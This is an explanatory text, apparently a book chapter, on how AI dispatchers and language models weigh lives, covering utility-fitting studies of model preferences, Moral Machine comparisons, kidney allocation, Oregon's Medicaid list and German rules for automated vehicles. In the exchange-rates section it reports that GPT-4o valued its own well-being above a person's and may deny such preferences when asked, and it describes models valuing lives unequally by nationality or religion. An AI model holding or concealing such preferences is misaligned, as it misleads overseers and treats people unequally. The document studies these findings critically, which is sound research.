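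A program that defers when its options are nearly tied must compare the best option with the second best. Vanderelst and Winfield's robot compares its best and worst actions instead, and intervenes only when they differ by more than 0.2. That test shows whether the choice of action matters, but the robot could still intervene when two rescues tie for best.

A person helps more when the dispatcher's model is wrong than when the scores are close. For instance, a crew member may be able to see a fishing boat that the model leaves out. The dispatcher should therefore accept corrections at any time, and ask a person for help when reports from the scene don't fit its model. Residents can decide how to settle near ties before an emergency, when there is time to ask them.

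## Measuring the values language models apply

A designer can find w in the code of the programs described so far, but a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, has no line of code that sets it. If the rescue service put such a model in charge of the boat, each choice of site would still imply a w above or below 1.5. That w would come from the training text and the feedback developers used afterwards, and it would depend on billions of internal numbers that nobody set by hand. Researchers therefore measure a model's values much as they measure a person's, by asking it to choose between outcomes.

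### Fitting utilities to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. Each question asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model picked each one. Here, "prefer" means only that a model picked one outcome more often than the other.

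They then fitted a random utility model in which each outcome has a mean utility μ and a variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The variances allow for more erratic answers about some outcomes than others. If x's mean utility is 1 higher than y's, the model picks x 84 per cent of the time when both variances are 0.5, but only 69 per cent of the time when both are 2. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, the researchers' program asked mainly about pairs with similar estimated utilities or few earlier comparisons.

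Mazeika and colleagues tested the answers for coherence in several ways:

- They looked for circles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x. Coin tosses would produce a circle in a quarter of all triples. The largest models produced one less than 1 per cent of the time.
- They checked whether the fitted utilities predicted answers left out of the fitting. The predictions were more accurate for larger models.
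- They compared the utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of its possible results. The gap shrank as models became more capable.
- They trained a simple statistical model to read the utilities from a language model's internal activity, and this also worked better in larger models.

The first two tests are easier to pass than they sound. A program that always picked the outcome with the longer description would rarely show circular preferences, and one number per outcome would predict its answers very well. The test with gambles is harder to pass and matters more to a utilitarian designer, because the expected utility formula depends on the property it measures.

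### Exchange rates between lives

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of people from different groups and fitted a curve to the utilities for each group X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

The exchange rate between two groups comes from the numbers of people at which their curves are equally high. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives were worth one atheist life. The model also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny such preferences if asked directly.

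If a model's curve for elderly people is ln N and its curve for children is ln N + 0.4, one child is worth e^0.4 = 1.49 elderly people, and the same ratio holds for larger groups. If the children's curve is 0.8 ln N + 0.4 instead, one child is still worth 1.49 elderly people, but 100 children are worth only 59 elderly people. A single exchange rate fully describes a model's choices only if the curves are equally steep.

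The logarithm also conflicts with utilitarian addition, since going from 1,000 survivors to 2,000 adds the same utility as going from one to two. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and the boat has a 0.16 probability of saving nobody at A and a 0.2 probability at B, so both options would have an expected utility of minus infinity. A designer could use the 1.49 as w in the ordinary sum, but the dispatcher would then no longer be maximising the utilities the researchers measured.

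### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their measurements in seven languages, with typing errors, differently phrased questions and other labels for the two options, and in the middle of long software records. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. This is good evidence that the broad ranking is stable. It is weaker evidence that exchange rates are stable, because the list includes items as different as a kayak and an asteroid, so the value of a child relative to an elderly person could change a good deal without much effect on the correlation.

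A critic who reran the experiment on lives with the released code found that wording had a much larger effect. The original question reads like a choice between two pieces of news, without stating that the people in the other option will die. When the critic added this, GPT-4o's rate fell from about 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives for one atheist life to 1.4, although the order of the groups stayed the same. The paper's first author replied that the team had meant to compare states of the world, not rescues that exclude each other, so the new wording described different states. The author also agreed that the models have no single utility function, and said that the rates come much closer to 1 when a model reasons before answering.

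The critic's wording suits a dispatcher better, because sending the boat to one site means leaving the other. The difference is large enough to change the decision. If a w measured this way fell from 5.9 to 1.4, the boat would go to the elderly pair instead of the child.

The order of the options affected close comparisons. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to answer "A", and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B", whichever outcome had that label. Averaging over both orders turns such a pair into a tie. Mazeika and colleagues think models express indifference this way when the question gives them no other way to do so. They also point out that utilities fitted after averaging predict other answers much better, which is a good reason to average. But a model that had not compared the outcomes at all would give the same answers as one that found them equally good.

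Other researchers found that letting a model abstain by choosing a neutral answer on a rating scale could also greatly change the cultural preferences it appeared to have. They presented this finding as context for the exchange rates.

### Newer models

The preferences of models released since then are also coherent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, with separate fits for religions, animal species, countries and political policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and subject.

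The blogger Arctotherium used a similar method on newer models in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* and again found unequal exchange rates. Only one model, Grok 4 Fast, valued lives roughly equally across race and sex. Since the method is similar, the size of these inequalities may also depend on wording.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies pairwise comparison to 2026 models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. It ranks prominent people, companies and countries with questions such as which of two people the model trusts more to do the right thing, presenting pairs in both orders and with several wordings. Like the kidney scores, these one-to-one comparisons rank the options but don't give an exchange rate between them. The dashboard also drops refusals, so if a model refused nine times out of ten, its ranking would be based only on the remaining tenth of its responses.

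A model can rank options consistently and still assign them inconsistent amounts. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied models that estimate what a person would pay for things, given a description of her preferences. If a model judges that she would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also judge that she would be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $10. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers. The models were judging on someone else's behalf, not stating their own preferences, but a dispatcher acting for a community would have to make the same kind of judgement.

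### Training a model to match a simulated assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's utilities. They chose as their target a citizens' assembly, a body of randomly selected people who deliberate on a public question, but they simulated the citizens:

1. They drew profiles from American census data, with details such as age, occupation, income and state, and assigned each person to the Democrats or the Republicans at random.
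2. For each of 12,746 pairs of outcomes, the language model Llama 3.3 70B played six of these citizens, and each one voted.
3. They trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on four fifths of the pairs, so that its probability of choosing an outcome would match that outcome's share of the six votes.

On the remaining pairs, the smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The researchers also report that the model's political bias visibly decreased.

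This shows that fairly simple training can change a model's answers to new questions of the same kind. It is weak evidence that the new answers represent Americans, because no American voted and the simulated citizens did not deliberate. The simulated Democrats were instructed not to assume far-left views and the simulated Republicans not to assume moderate ones, which probably moved the target to the right. Six votes is also a very small sample. In the boat's community, where 60 per cent favour A, six random residents would produce a majority for B 18 per cent of the time and a tie 28 per cent.

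### Moral Machine dilemmas and model size

Another way to judge a model's values is to compare its choices with people's. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) does this with dilemmas from the Moral Machine. Takemoto's earlier tests found that larger models answered more like people, but included only a few models. The new study covers 75 model configurations, with 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

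Takemoto generated 10,000 scenarios that varied the original nine factors. Models that reason at length before answering saw only the first 5,000 because they took longer. For each model, Takemoto calculated the average effect of each factor on its choices, as Awad and colleagues had done for people, and then measured the distance D between the two sets of nine effects:

D = √(Σ (model's effect − human effect)²)

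The distance from the human average, D, was proportional to S^−0.10, where S is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large was about 21 per cent closer to the human average, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Models that reasoned at length were closer than others of their size, especially among small models. Takemoto found no detectable effect of release date after controlling for size, but this was a weak test because 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025. Size explains about half of the variation in distance, and Takemoto had to use published estimates of the size of commercial models.

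The study measures how closely models resemble the average visitor to the Moral Machine, although Takemoto describes the trend as an improvement in moral judgement. The distance from that average doesn't show how a model differs. The effect of age on people's choices was 0.49, so a model that matched people on everything but age would be 0.49 from the average if it ignored age and 0.51 if it always spared the young. These distances are nearly equal, although only the second model would let age decide who lives. A model that ignored gender, fitness and social status would be 0.40 from the average, even though many people would trust it more for doing so.

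The nine effects are not value weights, so even a distance of zero would not give the dispatcher a value for w. It also would not show that the model's answers vary in the way that people's answers differ from one another, because a divided population and a single model that answers inconsistently can produce the same average effect.

### Priorities and indecision about kidneys

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in more detail, using earlier studies' questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

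When two patients differed only in age or in how much they drank, the models usually chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. They were less consistent about family dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependents. Using the eight types of patient from Freedman and colleagues' study, Dickerson and colleagues found that when considerations conflicted, people tended to put age before drinking, while many models did the opposite.

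Some models based their choices on a single feature. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits. People favoured the young too, but they ranked a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank above a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had skin cancer. A dispatcher that put age first as strictly as the DeepSeek models would send the boat to the child, no matter how many elderly people were at site A.

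The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across 14 questions that Dickerson and colleagues put to each model 60 times, the less popular patient received 17.3 per cent of people's choices but between 0.2 and 6.2 per cent of the models'. Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing many people with repeated answers from one model because anyone who deploys a model will query the same one repeatedly, so patients would face that model's range of answers.

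They also used some of the questions that Boerstler and colleagues had designed to divide opinion. On several of these, most models chose the patient most people had rejected. That need not be a serious fault, since people split almost evenly on one of Boerstler's cases. Choosing the minority's patient nearly every time is worse, because it turns an almost even disagreement into a fixed policy.

When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across most of the questions, but the models hardly ever did. The models also rarely abstained when the option was described differently, such as by saying that both patients deserved the kidney or that more information was needed. This seems to conflict with the idea that models always answer "A" as a substitute for a missing neutral option, since such models would be expected to use a neutral option when offered one.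 Perhaps these models had a firm rule for most kidney questions and so were not indifferent between the patients.

Training brought some models' decisions closer to people's. Dickerson and colleagues collected 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained four smaller models on the first 30 and tested them on the last ten. Qwen 3 14B did best of the four, with its accuracy rising from 58.0 to 76.7 per cent. A decision tree, a much simpler program that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, reached 77.6 per cent on the same data. When the coin toss was an option, the trained models began to choose it, but more than 60 per cent of these undecided answers came where the person had made a choice. The models also missed more than three quarters of the cases in which the person was undecided.

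### Training on an explicit utility function

Instead of copying people's decisions, a designer can write down a utility function and train a model on the choices it implies. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, did this with GPT-4o. They used two functions from economics. The first counts only the agent's own expected payoff. The second averages that payoff with the one the agent would receive if everybody acted as it does:

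u = (1 − κ) × (own payoff, given how others are expected to act) + κ × (own payoff, if others act the same way)

They set κ, the weight on the moral part, at 0.5. Neither function is utilitarian, since neither adds up everyone's payoffs, but a designer could use the same method with a utilitarian sum.

The training examples came from a game in which one player chooses to cooperate or defect, and the other sees that choice before making their own. Both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but a player does best by defecting against someone who cooperates. Lu and colleagues varied the payoffs, calculated the best strategy under each function, and wrote out the reasoning. For each function, they trained a separate version of the model on 400 of these examples.

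Before training, GPT-4o cooperated as first player 97 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for people, and changes in the payoffs made little difference. As second player it nearly always repaid cooperation. After training, the self-interested version never repaid it, and the moral version did so 89 per cent of the time. Lu and colleagues estimated from the moral version's choices that κ had risen from 0.05 to 0.41, close to the intended 0.5. The choices also implied a dislike of getting more than the other player, which the function did not include.

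The self-interested version made a clear mistake when it moved first. In one game, mutual cooperation gave each player 45 and mutual defection gave each 15. If only one player defected, the defector got 90 and the cooperator got 10. The model estimated that the second player would cooperate 50 per cent of the time after cooperation and 47 per cent of the time after defection. Cooperating therefore had an expected payoff of 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 10 = 27.5, and defecting had one of 0.47 × 90 + 0.53 × 15 = 50.25, but the model cooperated every time. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too many games in which cooperating first was the best move.

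The training also affected answers to questions outside the game. Both versions approved of a self-driving car that sacrifices its passengers to save more people. The self-interested version became less willing to buy one when family members would be riding in it, while the moral version's answers did not depend on who was inside.

A designer who specifies a utility function still has to measure what the model learned. If the rescue service trained a dispatch model to use a w of 1.6 but it learned 1.44, which is 10% too low, it would send the boat to the wrong site.

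### Survey answers and actions

Most of these studies record a model's answers to questions about imaginary choices. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This shows that the utilities carry over to open-ended answers, but the choices were still imaginary and had no consequences for the model.

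Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model works harder for outcomes it prefers. They asked seven models to write essays, grant summaries and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. In each task, they promised the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was judged the best. In one version of the task, this outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking of outcomes, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Other language models then compared the two pieces of work without seeing the promises.

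| Change to the instructions | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| Promising a preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promising a harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference to the work of any of the seven models on any of the four tasks. Urging the models to do well improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect improvement. The result for harmful outcomes shows that a promised outcome can affect the work, at least when it is something developers have probably trained models to avoid.

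This is strong evidence against treating the fitted utilities as motives. It is weaker evidence about a dispatcher, for which choosing the right site matters more than effort. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues had found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Survey answers may be a better guide to what a model chooses than to how much effort it makes.

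The preferences a language model shows can depend on how they are measured. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences estimated from survey-style choices with those estimated from strategic games. The survey-style choices implied more concern for the other player's payoff and for the environment. Every model put a high weight on the environment in the survey and a substantially lower one in the games. A designer who relied on the survey alone would have overestimated how much the models took others into account in the games.

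The rescue service could make the same comparison before giving a model control of the boat. Suppose the model's answer to a person trade-off gives a w of 1.6. The service could run the model on simulated accidents, keep each elderly person's survival gain at 0.6, and raise the child's gain until the model switches from A to B. If it switches at 0.9, it is acting on a w of 1.2 / 0.9 = 1.33. In the original accident, where the child's gain is 0.8, the model would send the boat to the elderly pair, although its survey answer implies the boat should go to the child.

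## Deciding whether public preferences should set the values

Suppose the rescue service knows that residents' w is 1.44 because it has surveyed a fair sample of them, repeated the close questions and fitted a sound model. It still has to decide whether the dispatcher should use that number.

### The case for asking the public

The Moral Machine's designers would leave regulation to policy experts, but they think experts do the job better if they know what people prefer. They do not claim that majorities are always right. An expert who knows that a decision departs from a popular view can explain it and prepare for opposition.

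Part of their case is that no moral theory is generally accepted. Utilitarians add up benefits and harms, other philosophers put rights or desert first, and engineers can't wait for them to agree. Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, suggest using public preferences as a tie-breaker when experts disagree. If the rescue service's experts agreed only that w lies between 1 and 2, the service would use the residents' value of 1.44 and send the boat to site A. This gives the public a modest role, which is easier to defend than letting a survey decide everything.

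The public also bears the risk, and a survey gives pedestrians who will never own a self-driving car some say in how it behaves.

Unpopular rules could also delay the switch to safer cars. Suppose conventional cars kill 100 people a year, automated cars with the best possible rule would kill 20, and automated cars with a more popular rule would kill 21. If insisting on the best rule delays the switch by a year, 79 more people die that year than would have died under the popular rule. The best rule then saves only one more life a year, so it would take 79 years to make up for those deaths. A utilitarian could therefore adopt the popular rule without thinking it is right. The argument depends on how long an unpopular rule would delay adoption, which is hard to know in advance.

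Some critics fear that the surveys make people wary of automated vehicles by drawing attention to frightening accidents. The Moral Machine's designers tested this and found no statistical evidence that seeing the dilemmas reduced trust in the vehicles. Others object that people's answers differ from what they would do at the wheel. The designers reply that this difference is an advantage, because a car can follow people's considered judgement instead of a frightened driver's reflexes.

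### From what people prefer to what a machine should do

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, object that surveys supply the wrong kind of information. (This Kim is not the one who built the hierarchical model of Moral Machine answers.) The residents' w of 1.44 is a fact about them, and it doesn't follow that the boat ought to go to site A unless the designer adds a moral premise, such as that the dispatcher ought to follow the residents' average. Philosophers call leaving out such a premise deriving an "ought" from an "is".

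Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, reject the general premise that machines ought to reflect the preferences we observe in people, because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users and was soon repeating their racist remarks. A robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians, but on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle. If trainers shield a machine from bad examples, their own principles determine what it learns, and Kim and colleagues want them to state and justify those principles.

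Slavery is a counterexample to the general premise that public preferences should set the values, but a defender of surveys can offer a narrower premise. When informed experts cannot agree and no option violates anyone's rights, the people who bear the risk should decide. Slavery does not count against this version because it violates rights. The narrower premise is still a moral claim that needs a defence, as does any other starting point. Kim and colleagues say that their 2021 paper does not try to defend the principles they would use themselves.

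Their distinction between preference and well-being is a more serious problem for a utilitarian designer. A resident may have a w of 2 because a child has more life ahead, or because she finds old people tiresome. She would answer that the boat should go to the child in either case, but a utilitarian would accept only the extra years as a reason. Kim and colleagues conclude that a fitted utility function is at best a rough indicator of what utilitarians care about.

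Kim and colleagues also warn that averaging can build in prejudice. If people in some country value members of a minority less, cars programmed to follow the national average will give those people less weight. The Moral Machine avoided this by leaving race out of its dilemmas, but Kim and colleagues reply that this was itself an ethical choice, so the results are neither an accurate picture of the culture nor a justified set of values. They are right that it was an ethical choice, but experts who exclude race and then ask the public about other matters are applying a principle first, which is roughly what Kim and colleagues recommend. Prejudice is harder to deal with when it enters through a permitted feature such as social status, which respondents may associate with race.

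Replacing the public with experts would not remove the problem. The Andersons, who built Jeremy, later trained a program on the judgements of professional ethicists. But Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which irrelevant factors swayed ethicists about as much as they swayed other people.

### Oregon's list of treatments

In 1990 Oregon tried to set priorities for Medicaid, its health insurance programme for people on low incomes, with a formula based partly on surveyed values. It wanted to cover more people by paying for fewer treatments, so a state commission had to rank more than 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments.

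The commission had interviewers telephone about 1,000 residents, who rated health problems on a scale from 0, as bad as death, to 100, good health. It combined the ratings with doctors' estimates of what each treatment achieved, and ranked the treatments by

cost per unit of benefit = cost / (gain in quality of life × years the gain lasts)

The physician David Hadorn published some of the figures in 1991. The last column follows from the others.

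| Treatment | Cost | Gain in quality of life | Years | Cost per unit of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splint for a disorder of the jaw joint | $98.51 | 0.16 | 5 | $123.1 |
| Surgery for appendicitis | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | $123.4 |

The splint for a sore jaw ranked one place above the operation for appendicitis, although appendicitis can kill. According to the formula, the operation does about 58 times as much good as the splint and costs about 58 times as much. Residents had rated how bad various conditions were, but nobody had asked them whether they would rather treat 58 sore jaws or save one person's life. The formula produced that trade-off by multiplying and adding.

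Hadorn thought the formula conflicted with the "rule of rescue", the strong sense of duty people feel towards an identifiable person whose life is in danger. Other critics blamed crude estimates of costs and benefits, and bad data probably explain some of the odd rankings. But a splint and a life-saving operation were ranked next to each other, so correcting a small error would only have swapped them and left their priorities almost the same.

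Oregon's commission abandoned the draft and instead sorted treatments into 17 broad categories, with those that prevent death and restore full health near the top. It then moved individual treatments by hand where their position looked unreasonable. In 1992 the federal government refused to approve the plan, partly because ratings of life with a disability could discriminate against disabled people. Many of those ratings came from people who had never had the conditions they were rating. Oregon revised its method and won approval in 1993.

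Kim and colleagues' worry about prejudice therefore applied in practice in Oregon. But the commissioners rejected the draft because its results conflicted with ordinary moral judgement, so the case supports showing people the results rather than ignoring what they think. Before programming anything, the rescue service could tell residents that a w of 1.44 means saving fifteen elderly people rather than ten children, and ask whether they accept that.

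### Whether dilemmas are the right thing to study

A different objection is that such dilemmas hardly ever happen. In the Moral Machine's cases, a car is travelling too fast near a crossing, its brakes have failed, and the pedestrians stay where they are. Engineers could do more good by preventing these situations than by deciding whom the car should hit.

The European Commission's *Ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (2020) makes a version of this objection, although Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's designers, chaired the expert group that wrote it. The group says that dilemmas are not the most urgent safety issue and that partly automated cars may cause more frequent problems. It cites a simulator study in which the automation failed just before a curve, and none of the drivers, who had two seconds to react, kept the car on the road.

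The Moral Machine's designers reply that ordinary driving involves small versions of the same trade-offs. A car between a lorry and a cyclist has to leave some amount of room for each, and over millions of miles these choices affect who dies. The designers imagine conventional cars that kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Program A would kill 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, while program B would kill 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both programs kill 20 people, so they are equally good if every death counts the same, but giving even slightly more weight to passengers favours B and giving more to cyclists favours A.

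*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* proposes a way to handle such cases without asking whose life is worth more. Researchers would compare the harm each group of road users suffers with the time it spends on the road. If cyclists suffered a disproportionate share, cars could slow down near them or give them more space, as long as total harm to other groups did not rise above its existing level. This would favour program A, because 19 of the 20 people killed under program B would be cyclists.

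The reply justifies studying how cars share out risk, but it is less convincing as a defence of using the Moral Machine's data to do so. Visitors to the site chose between certain deaths, and its designers say the answers are only a starting point for questions about risk. The objection is much weaker in the rescue boat case, because a dispatcher with one boat and two calls has to choose no matter what it did beforehand, while a car can usually avoid choosing between people by driving carefully.

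### Official rules for automated vehicles

Weighing people by age may also violate their rights, however popular it is. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) took this view. A former constitutional judge chaired the commission, and its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Several of its 20 rules limit what a utilitarian designer may do:

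- Rule 2 puts the protection of individuals ahead of utilitarian considerations. It allows the state to license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving.
- Rule 7 requires a car to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people.
- Rule 8 says that a choice between one life and another depends on the particular situation, so nobody can program it in a way that is beyond ethical question.
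- Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age or gender, and forbids offsetting victims against one another. It adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

The commission knew that following rule 7 could have bad results. Hitting a road tanker instead of a person might cause an oil spill, and damage to a power grid might put a whole city at risk. The commission kept the rule because cars could follow it and it offered the greatest reduction in accidents in most cases. A utilitarian who prefers fixed rules to case-by-case calculation would give a similar reason.

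Rule 9 looks contradictory, since a program that reduces the number of injuries seems to offset some victims against others. The commission's explanation depends on when the decision is made. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview from the Technical University of Munich, a member of the commission points out that the people on the plane are identifiable individuals. Someone who programs a car years in advance doesn't know who the victims will be. The commission compares such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who they will be.

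The explanation holds only if the program reduces every road user's risk equally. Suppose each of the three people in the boat case were equally likely to be in any of the three positions. A rule that sends the boat to A would give each of them a 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4 chance of rescue, compared with 1/3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.27 for a rule that sends it to B. All three would have reason to accept the rule that favours A. But people know how old they are, and if accidents usually endangered several elderly people at one site and a single child at another, the rule would work against children nearly every time and the condition would fail.

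The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving could not agree on cases where several people are already in danger and the only question is how many to save. It thought choosing the fewest deaths would seem reasonable there, but asked for further study. The boat case is one of these, because the dispatcher doesn't endanger anybody. The German approach would therefore rule out a w based on age but leave open whether saving two people should take priority over saving one.

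Awad and colleagues complain that the commission's rules are firm where few people disagree and vague where many do. But the rule against considering age is firm, and many people disagree with it: the Moral Machine's visitors spared the younger group about three quarters of the time. A survey can't settle this disagreement between the commission and the public. If people have a right not to have a machine rank them by age, they keep that right even if a majority would like the machine to do so. A utilitarian could reply that saving a child with 70 years left to live instead of an adult with 10 shows no disrespect to the adult, and that health planners already count years this way.

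Governments have mostly followed the commission. Traffic Technology Today reported that the German cabinet adopted an action plan to implement its results. In 2021 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to require driverless cars to give human life the highest priority and not to weigh people by personal features. The European Union's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles contain a similar ban. Neither provision addresses whether a car may save the larger number. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 instead sets a general safety standard, that of a careful and competent human driver.

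In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz manager told a magazine that the company's self-driving cars would save their occupants first. Daimler, the parent company, responded that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives.

### Whether a machine can avoid the numbers

Some critics of utilitarian machines object to using numbers at all. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* illustrates the objection with John, who arrives fifteen minutes late for George's wedding and offers him $15 to make up for it. Any sum would offend George, because John has misunderstood what friendship is.

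*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* replies that every machine ethics, including one based on duties, has to put numbers on values. Its example is EthEl, a robot the Andersons designed to remind an elderly patient to take her medicine. The robot has duties to prevent harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy, and each action gets a score from −2 to 2 on each duty. At first a reminder scores 0, 0 and −1, for a total of −1, and staying silent scores 0, 0 and 2, for a total of 2, so the robot stays silent. Once missing the medicine becomes dangerous, a reminder scores 2, 2 and −1, for a total of 3, and the robot speaks. The paper adds that doctors ask patients to rate their pain from 1 to 10, and that patients can usually answer after some hesitation.

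The reply refutes anyone who thinks a machine could follow duties without measuring them. But the measurements don't have to be added together. Awad and colleagues' version of the care robot contacts a doctor if accepting the patient's refusal would cause any harm, or if it would deprive her of a substantial benefit when contacting the doctor would reduce her autonomy only slightly. Under these thresholds, no gain in autonomy can make up for harm. The designer still has to set the thresholds, but doesn't have to decide how much autonomy is worth a given amount of harm.

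A hard constraint, such as the German ban on using age, needs no numerical weight. Designers still need numbers when outcomes are uncertain. For example, if a car is forbidden to sacrifice bystanders, its designers must decide whether a one-in-a-million chance of hitting one counts as a sacrifice.

### Constraints first, utilities second

Kim and colleagues propose a design in which utility matters only among options that have already passed two other tests:

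- Generalisation. An agent's reasons must still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. An ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip to save time fails this test if other drivers would then start ignoring sirens.
- Autonomy. An agent must not act in a way that it has to believe is incompatible with someone else's ethical plans, unless that person has given informed consent.

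This design uses public opinion as evidence about facts. A survey could show whether drivers would ignore overused sirens. It could also show whether drivers in a given country expect others to push into traffic from a side street, which affects how dangerous that is. The utilitarian test then uses that danger to compare the options, but nobody infers from people's approval that pushing in is right.

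This is a clear answer to the is–ought objection, but the tests are too crude for decisions about risk. Kim and colleagues imagine a pedestrian who runs in front of a car that has another car close behind it. Failing to brake is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, so it violates her autonomy. Braking passes the tests because the driver behind might avoid a crash, "even if this is improbable". The car must therefore brake, and nobody needs to calculate utilities. By the same reasoning, the car would have to brake even if braking had a 99 per cent chance of killing five people behind it.

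In the boat case, if nobody survives without the boat, going to A is incompatible with the child's plans, and going to B is incompatible with the plans of the two elderly people. Read literally, the autonomy test then rules out both options. If everyone has a small chance of surviving without the boat, both options pass, and the designers still need w because the choice depends on utilities again. Kim and colleagues define utility as something the agent is rationally committed to valuing, such as happiness, so the survey's 1.44 would not be enough. A designer who measured happiness by years of healthy life would get a w of 7 and send the boat to the child.

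### Principles learned from short cases

Awad and colleagues divide the work between experts and the public in a different way:

1. Experts choose the features that may conflict, and can leave out any they consider improper.
2. Researchers write vignettes, which are short cases that set these features against one another.
3. Members of the public say which action they prefer in each case, and the majority's answer stands.
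4. A program searches for conditions that separate the preferred actions from the rejected ones. It produces a rule the machine can apply and a policy people can read.

One study used about 15,500 answers from about 1,200 people to 16 of the Moral Machine's dilemmas. In each dilemma, the two sides differed in number (one person or two), gender, and whether they were crossing legally. In all 16, most respondents spared those crossing legally.

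One condition about legality would therefore fit all the answers. But the program's rule also contains conditions on the numbers of men and women each action spares, which nothing in the answers required. If a German car used this rule, its decisions could depend on people's sex, the kind of personal feature that rule 9 forbids using. Awad and colleagues interpret the readable policy as favouring legality, but the conditions they print allow an action that scores three points worse on legality than its alternative. Their worked table appears to use the answers they had invented for an earlier demonstration. With the public's answers, the same steps would require the action to score three points better.

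These mistakes are easy to fix, and anyone can find them by checking sixteen cases by hand. This is an advantage over a neural network, whose reasons nobody could check this way. A deeper weakness is that the experts' choice of features can determine the result. Awad and colleagues recognise this and suggest that citizens could help choose the features, with experts screening the list. The experts would also have to watch for majority answers that work against minorities.

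The mixed designs send the boat to different sites even though they all use the same survival estimates.

| Design | What the residents supply | w | The boat goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts allow w to range from 1 to 2, and a survey breaks the tie | A value weight | 1.44 | A |
| Experts forbid the use of age, and the dispatcher saves the greatest expected number | Nothing about age | 1 | A |
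| The dispatcher applies constraints, then maximises years of healthy life | Facts about consequences | 7 | B |

The agreement between the first two rows depends on the details of this accident. If the child's gain in survival chance were 0.9 instead of 0.8, site B would score 1.30 with the surveyed weight and 0.9 under the ban on using age. The boat would then go to the child with the surveyed weight, but still to the elderly pair under the ban.

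The rescue service therefore has to decide whether age may count at all before it asks residents how much it should count. It could also ask residents whether age may count, after they have heard the arguments about rights and years of life.
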